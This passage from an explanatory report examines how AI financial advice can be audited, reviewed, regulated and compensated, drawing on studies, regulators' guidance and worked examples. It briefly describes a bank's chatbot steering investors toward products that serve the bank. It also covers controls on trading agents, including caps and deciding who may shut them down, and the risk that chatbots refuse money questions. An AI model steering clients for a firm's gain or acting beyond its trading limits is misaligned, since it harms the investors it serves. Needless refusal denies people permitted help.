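| A comparison platform | The platform for directing her to a product, and the provider for carrying out the transaction |
| An AI agent she chose herself | She is responsible for where it directs her, and the provider for carrying out the transaction |

Suppose the 60-year-old asks her own AI agent where to invest, and it sends her to a broker that correctly carries out her order for £54,000 of shares. The error was in the recommendation, and under Mills's outline she may be responsible for that herself.

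### What an investigator can inspect

A licensed adviser's file is often a poor record of what happened, as the British Steel reviews showed. Clients also leave things out. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which people were less willing to share information with a financial adviser when their trouble came from frivolous spending than when it came from a medical emergency. If a client doesn't disclose that spending, an investigator won't find it in the file.

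A chatbot conversation, by contrast, is a complete record of what both sides wrote, but the user may hold the only accessible copy, and she could delete or alter it. If nobody mentions retirement in a meeting with a licensed adviser, that is evidence against the adviser, who had a duty to ask, while the same omission in a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot shows only that the user didn't mention it.

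An investigator can also put the client's case to the model again. Suppose the client says the model recommended 90 per cent in shares. Bakshi and colleagues found that a model given the same prompt twice usually gives nearly the same answer, so if twenty repeats all come out near 55 per cent, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the model has changed, something else in her conversation affected the answer, or she has misreported it. If the repeats come out near 90, the investigator can change her retirement date from three years away to twenty. If the recommendation stays the same, the model must not have taken the date into account.

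No one can run this test fairly on a human adviser, who would remember the first meeting and might take more care the next time. Bakshi and colleagues published their code and all 77,014 of the replies they collected, so that a regulator or firm can run the same kind of audit on other systems. Such records also help people find the auditor's mistakes. In an early run of 7,182 requests, the researchers overstated every client's willingness to take risks by one point, because the source file stored a 0-to-10 scale as 1 to 11. They excluded that run from the analysis but published it with the rest.

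The repeat test works best when the investigator knows exactly what the client used. Researchers can send a prompt straight to a named model, but a consumer app may add hidden instructions, memories of earlier conversations and web results. Models also change often. If a client complains three years after the advice, the model that gave it may no longer be available, and the investigator would have to rely on whatever records the company kept.

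### Whether clients notice

Most redress starts with a client who thinks something is wrong, but many clients who get bad advice are satisfied with it. In the Australian study of retirement advice described earlier, at most 14 per cent of customers had doubts about their advice. Even if all the doubters were among the 39 per cent whose advice was poor, nearly two-thirds of that group thought their advice was good. The sample was small, but a system that relies on complaints would have missed most of these cases.

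Clients may be even less inclined to question a chatbot. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants, with money at stake, received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Those advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often and were more satisfied. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

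ChatGPT's recommendations may have deserved the greater trust. But Merkle also found that participants' preference for AI weakened when they could see how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice. Clients who judge by results will tend to complain after the market falls, whether or not the advice was bad. A client whose portfolio is far too cautious may never complain, because they may never see a loss.

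Chatbots can also help clients complain about human advisers. The ombudsman estimates, from a small sample, that AI contributed to up to 35 per cent of replies to its initial assessments. AI makes some of these replies clearer, particularly those from people who find writing difficult, but others cite laws and past decisions that don't exist. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30 per cent of a client's compensation, have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200. Caseworkers have to check all of this, which delays other people's cases.

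### Whether a professional catches the error

A firm could have a professional check the chatbot's advice before the client sees it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this at a large German savings bank in 2021. The AI was a neural network, not a language model, and was trained on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans as possible investments, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating, and they made the final decision. They earned €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation proved correct.

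The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30 per cent of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so one side had to be right whenever they disagreed. In 100 recommendations, the bankers were right in roughly 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements and the AI in 16 or 17.

The earlier formula for reviewed drafts gives a fuller picture. If the AI was wrong about 30 per cent of the loans, as it was about the ten loans that customers later saw, the bankers missed 55 per cent of its errors and spoiled about 24 per cent of its correct recommendations:

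$$0.30 \times 0.55 + 0.70 \times 0.24 \approx 0.33.$$

The bankers corrected many mistakes but introduced at least as many. The test was harder for them than a normal review because they saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so they didn't always know they were overruling it.

The researchers then offered the ten loans to customers visiting two of the bank's branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. Some were told that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The two sources gave identical advice on four of the loans. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79 per cent of the time when a banker had taken part and 68 per cent when the AI had worked alone.

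Another group received the banker's advice without learning that AI had contributed, and followed it about as closely as customers who knew. So the customers don't seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable with advice from a person. In the branches, the effect was strongest for the riskier loans.

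Customers gained from following the advice more closely because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who had a banker involved earned 45 per cent more. They based this estimate on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives heavy weight to investments that returned little or nothing, so the gain in euros was probably smaller. They warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

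Greater trust also raises the standard a reviewer has to meet. Suppose customers follow good and bad advice equally readily, and 30 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. Customers would act on about 20 of the wrong ones if the advice came from the AI alone, and about 24 if it carried a banker's name. The banker would have to remove about one error in seven to bring the number back to 20. A firm that measures only whether customers accept the reviewed advice would count the review as a success even if the banker removed no errors, so it also needs to compare error rates before and after the review.

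Studies of other professions give mixed results. Yang and colleagues cite research in which doctors and judges often discounted AI advice, sometimes making the outcome worse. They also cite a study of recruiters who screened CVs less well because they trusted a good AI too much. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, since in one experiment they led people to adjust too far towards its predictions. But a 2024 study by Lu and Zhang found that people can improve on the AI when they have well-calibrated information and clear explanations.

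The German bankers and the AI saw the same seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, so the bankers had little to add except their own judgement. A reviewer of the 60-year-old's portfolio, however, could ring her and ask when she plans to retire.

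## Oversight matched to each kind of error

The German bankers who reviewed an AI's risk ratings introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected, so firms need safeguards other than human review. Several exist, each suited to a particular kind of error. But regulators can require them only for the advisers their rules cover, and those rules mostly leave out general-purpose chatbots.

### The rules in December 2026

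FINRA, which regulates American brokers, added a section on generative AI to its annual report of December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). It suggests that firms test a model's accuracy, log its prompts and answers, record which version they used and when, and have people check the output. These steps are optional, but a firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business.

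The next edition of FINRA's oversight report came out in December 2026. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA is most concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. It suggests firms keep agents away from trading and payment systems and decide in advance who may shut the agents down.

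The SEC has no rule specific to AI advice. In 2023 it proposed to stop firms from using predictive technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). It dropped the plan in June 2025, and the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) confirms that any future rule would need a new proposal. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that it is a mistake to think AI needs an entirely new regime, and that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy.

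That principle is hard to apply when the tool belongs to someone else. Some American brokers now let customers connect another company's AI agent to their trading accounts. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress point out in a letter to SEC Chair Atkins that the brokers' disclosures disclaim any duty to supervise or audit these agents, while the agents' developers operate largely outside securities law. They asked when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The SEC was still undecided earlier in the year, when one of its directors asked the industry how securities law should treat AI, according to Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026).

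Greubel and colleagues explain that, under the EU's main investment rules, a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice, but one that recommends only a provider may not be. The EU's AI Act adds little, since it does not list personal investment advice as a high-risk use and bans manipulative AI only where the system impairs people's decisions and causes significant harm. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for decisions made with AI, including tools that staff use without permission.

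Britain loosened its rules in April 2026 to reach more people, allowing authorised firms to offer targeted support, a ready-made suggestion for a group of people in similar circumstances. This is cheaper than individual advice, but an error in defining a group affects everyone in it. A group made up of employees over 55 with large cash savings would include both a 60-year-old who retires in three years and a colleague who plans to work until 75, and the same suggestion may not suit both.

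| Authority | What applies to AI advice | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The same rules as for any other tool | Outside, because it oversees only its members |
| SEC | Best-interest and fiduciary duties | Unsettled |
| FCA | Existing rules, including the Consumer Duty | Outside, in the FCA's view, which some lawyers dispute |
| EU regulators | Investment rules, plus a duty to disclose that a system is AI | Possibly inside, if they recommend particular investments |
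| ASIC | The same duties for automated and human advice | Inside only if their answers count as financial product advice |

### What bans on commission did

Britain and Australia have both tried the strictest remedy for conflicts of interest, a ban on commission. Britain banned it on advised sales of investment products at the end of 2012 and raised the qualifications advisers needed. A review that the FCA commissioned two years later found that product charges had fallen by at least as much as the old commission, and that sales had moved away from the products that used to pay advisers most.

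But more people then invested without advice. The share of retail investment products bought this way rose from about 40 per cent before the ban to about two-thirds a few years later. Some of these buyers had found cheap online platforms and did not want an adviser. Others may have been deterred by the fee. If advice costs a firm £800 to produce, that is 0.8 per cent of a £100,000 portfolio but 4 per cent of a £20,000 one. Under commission, profits from large sales could cover the cost of advising small savers.

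Australia banned most commission on new investment business from July 2013 and ended commission under older arrangements in 2021. The number of licensed advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2019 to about 16,000 in 2023, and the typical annual fee rose from about A$2,500 in 2018 to about A$4,000. During the same years, the large banks left the advice business after a public inquiry into misconduct, and advisers had to pass a new exam, so the ban was probably not the main cause of these changes.

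The British evidence suggests that banning advisers' commission can correct the choice of product but also somewhat reduce access to advice. Such a ban does not address firms that earn their money in other ways, as Schwab did from its clients' cash.

### Conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it has a poor record. Indian insurance agents moved to products that the disclosure rule did not cover, and the bank's chatbot steered investors just as effectively when they knew of the bank's interest. Greubel and colleagues therefore propose a screen for dominated products, which a firm could recommend only if it recorded a reason specific to the client. For example, the client might already own the more expensive fund and would pay more tax by selling it than she would save in charges.

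The screen is easy to automate, because a program can compare charges on every recommendation. It would also work on human advisers, and would have caught many of the endowment policies that Indian agents sold. The SEC's best-interest rule is already consistent with this approach, and firms can't remedy a breach of it through disclosure alone.

If "available" means available from the firm giving the advice, that firm could evade the screen by offering only its own expensive fund. European law lets a firm advise on a limited range of products if it discloses the limit. The comparison would therefore have to include products the firm doesn't sell.

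The screen would also have missed Schwab's conflict, because cash protects a client when shares fall and so is not dominated. To catch such conflicts, a supervisor needs to know how much the firm earns from each option. Schwab made about $150 a year from the client with $50,000 in the earlier example. A supervisor could require a firm to report this figure and to show what portfolio it would recommend if it earned nothing from the cash. SEC examiners already plan to look at fee conflicts over the coming year (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

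Greubel and colleagues also suggest using customer feedback to detect bad advice. In their experiment, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A firm could detect that gap with a few hundred ratings if a chatbot always gave bad advice. But if only one recommendation in twenty were bad, the average rating would fall by less than 0.02, and the firm would need tens of thousands of ratings to distinguish that drop from ordinary variation.

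### Advice that doesn't fit

The best test of fit is the consistency check described earlier, which changes one fact about the client. If the 60-year-old's retirement moves from three years away to twenty, the recommended share in equities should rise. Experts disagree about how much, so a regulator could begin by requiring only a change in the right direction.

Some facts should not change the portfolio that a drafting assistant recommends. The assistant should recommend the same portfolio whether or not it knows the adviser's own investments, a test that Gemini 2 Flash-Lite failed. Labelling the client a woman should not lower her share in equities when everything else stays the same.

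Tests that change one fact at a time can miss faults that appear only when certain facts are combined. A model might use the retirement date when a client calls herself moderate but not when she calls herself adventurous. A firm that tested the date only on moderate clients would miss this. Ten facts with two possible values each make 1,024 different clients, which is too many for mystery shoppers but not for software. Bakshi and colleagues paid about 0.2 cents per request, so testing each client twice would cost about $4. Longer answers would cost more, but not enough to matter to a bank.

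Supervisors can do the same with human advisers on a smaller scale. The Indian audit did this by randomly varying what its visitors said they needed.

Bakshi and colleagues warn that this kind of testing rewards a model for responding to what clients say, so a model that overreacts to one unreliable answer will score well. Firms also need to test the model twice on the same client, using the different answers that people give on different days.

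### Unstable answers about risk

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice more stable. The simplest was to add a sentence to the prompt saying that people often answer the risk question differently two years later. This reduced the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 percentage points for six of the seven models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models relied less on the risk answer and mostly made up for it by relying more on age.

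The models also moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. They put 22 per cent in stocks for people who had refused all risk, and cut the stock share by 6 to 8 points for people who gave the two most risk-tolerant answers. If the models had discounted the answer as test theory recommends, the average recommendation would have changed by only about 2 points. With the warning, six models raised it by 3.1 to 8.8 points.

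The second method was to add each client's answers to three questions about how likely they were to put part of their income into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swing shrank for most models, but the differences between clients shrank about as much, so a client who gave inconsistent answers still got inconsistent advice. Average advice also became 6 to 12 points more cautious, with less money in stocks.

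A good adviser should ignore a mistaken answer and follow a deliberate change. The scripted test described earlier also compared the clarifying question with the warning, and the question did much better. The researchers fixed the test's plan and analysis before collecting any answers.

| How the model advised | Change in stocks after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
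|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| With the warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| After one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

Without the question, the model could not tell the two kinds of client apart, so the warning halved both numbers. Putting the question and its answer into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the information itself. In practice, the adviser must first notice that there is something to ask about. A bank could compare the answer with last year's, but a chatbot may have no earlier answer.

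The 60-year-old needs to be asked when she will spend the money, because her problem is her capacity for loss. If she were asked to clarify her answer instead, she would confirm that she is adventurous, and the models would put slightly more of her money in stocks.

Bakshi and colleagues also suggest averaging several questions that measure the same attitude, a remedy they didn't test. If one question has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ equally good ones has reliability

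$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Averaging three questions would raise the American survey's reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. By the discount formula used earlier, an adviser could follow about 60 per cent of a change in the averaged answer, compared with a third for a single question. Firms that prefer to discount an answer should do it in the program's code, where an auditor can check the calculation, rather than by telling the model to be careful.

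### Wrong facts and rules

A test bank in which each answer has a date is a good way to check for errors of fact. The tax on the £20,000 gain in the earlier example depends on whether the investor sold before or after the rates changed in October 2024. A model needs to apply both the old and new rates correctly, because people sort out their tax long after they sell.

A firm should run the whole test bank before release, after every change of model, and whenever the tax rules change. It can't assume that a new version of a model will get right everything the old one did. The rough equivalent for British investment advisers is having to pass exams and then complete 35 hours of further training a year.

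A perfect score on a larger question bank is stronger evidence of a low error rate. A model with a true error rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of answering $n$ questions without a mistake. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a perfect score on 300 questions is about 5 per cent, so such a score is good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. By the same standard, a perfect score on the 15 questions that Which? used would be consistent with an error rate of up to 18 per cent.

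These figures hold only for questions like those in the question bank. They are a poor guide to what happens when users leave out a vital fact, so the bank should also include incomplete questions, where the right response is to ask for the missing fact, and questions with false premises, such as a £25,000 ISA allowance. When an answer should come from a lookup tool, the test should check that the figure found is the one the client asked about. GPT-4.1 failed this check when it reported the growth of a fund's assets as new money coming in.

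Consumer groups and regulators can run such tests on general-purpose chatbots without the developers' cooperation, as Which? and Saturn did. They can publish the results by model and date, though they can't force a company to fix the errors they find.

### Faults that reach many clients

A test bank won't catch every fault, and one that gets through may affect every client. Releasing software in stages limits the damage. Suppose a fault in a new version costs each client £1 a day, and the firm has 10,000 clients. If the firm gives the new version to 100 clients for 30 days and then to 1,000 for another 30, clients lose £33,000 in total, compared with £600,000 if all 10,000 had received it on the first day.

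A staged rollout works only if somebody notices the fault before the final stage. Betterment's coding errors went on for years. One of them affected about 600 joint trust accounts, and a rollout to a random 1 per cent of accounts would have reached only about six of those. A better method is to run old client files, covering every type of account, through both the old and new versions of the software before any client receives the new one, and to investigate each difference in the results.

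Incident reports help when several firms use the same model. If one firm finds that the model misstates a pension rule, the others need to know that day. If firms recorded the model version, as FINRA suggests, and included it in their reports, other firms could tell whether they use the same model. Atkins said that errors in widely used tools could spread at an alarming speed.

Agents that trade need limits too. Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC requires caps on order size, approval before trades, transaction logs or a dispute process. A cap would give the customer time to notice an agent's mistaken view, though it would not correct it. If the 60-year-old's agent could move only 5 per cent of her money a day, it would need eighteen days to put 90 per cent into shares. Kohli's simulations suggest that slower trading would also reduce the pressure on markets.

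Redress for shared faults needs larger reserves than redress for ordinary bad advice. Suppose that each of the 10,000 clients in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of bad advice in a year, and that each victim is owed £14,400. Claims average £7.2 million a year whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are unrelated, a reserve of about £7.8 million covers the average plus two standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.01, the same cover takes about £13.5 million. If the errors always happen together, claims total £144 million one year in twenty.

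An insurer that sets its premiums from the average would therefore run out of money in the year when clients needed it. Britain's compensation scheme can spread such a bill over many financial firms, but makers of general-purpose chatbots don't pay into it, and their users can't claim from it. Including these chatbots would require a change in the law.

### Cost and access

Firms may object to the cost of this testing, most of which is expert time, since somebody has to write the questions, keep the answers up to date and judge the hard cases. Bakshi and colleagues spent only about $98 on computing for their main audit and $64 for the clarification test. A firm with 200 clients can't spread the cost of expert time as widely as a company with millions of users can. Suppliers could do most of the testing once and share the results, leaving each firm to test the product list and instructions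 it has added.

A more serious objection is that strict rules might reduce access by leading companies to withdraw their services or make chatbots refuse questions about money. In the earlier comparison of a slightly inaccurate robo-adviser with staying in cash, a rule that removed the robo-adviser's error entirely would do more harm than good if it drove more than about a fifth of clients back to cash.

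In the same comparison, a 50-point error left the client worse off than holding cash, so strict controls are easiest to justify for large errors, such as heavy exposure to shares just before retirement. A published test result may be enough for a recommendation that is slightly too cautious.

King's College London warns that its finding about advisers' fees does not justify replacing regulated advice with a chatbot. People with small savings may have debts or benefits at stake, and the tests, which used invented wealthy clients, did not cover those situations.

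### Clients' wishes and a double standard

A control that makes advice more consistent can also override the client. How much risk to take is partly her decision, and a model that puts 22 per cent of her money into stocks after she has refused all risk replaces her stated choice. Bakshi and colleagues regard this as a correction if she ticked the wrong box and as an override if she meant her answer. A single answer can't show which is the case, so they prefer remedies that gather more information from her.

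Capacity for loss is different because it depends on facts rather than her wishes, and the British suitability rules already treat it as a limit. The 60-year-old may still buy the shares herself. An adviser respects her choice more by explaining what a crash would cost her than by giving her a cautious portfolio without telling her.

Defenders of AI can also object that nobody tests human advisers this way. Advisers in the same office disagree widely about the same client, and Australian reviewers rated 39 per cent of a small sample of retirement advice as poor. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that the models are worse than people. If a regulator kept a chatbot off the market because of an error rate that licensed advisers exceed, clients would be worse off.

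Part of the answer is to test human advisers more. Once a year, a bank could give all its advisers the same ten invented clients, as Baeckström and Matkovskyy did with 190 advisers, and look into the widest disagreements. The advisers would know they were taking a test but would find it hard to fake agreement with colleagues whose answers they couldn't see.

There is still good reason to be stricter with advisers when a single mistake can reach more people. A rule that became stricter as more clients depended on one source of advice would apply to both a popular chatbot and a bank that gave thousands of human advisers the same sales target.
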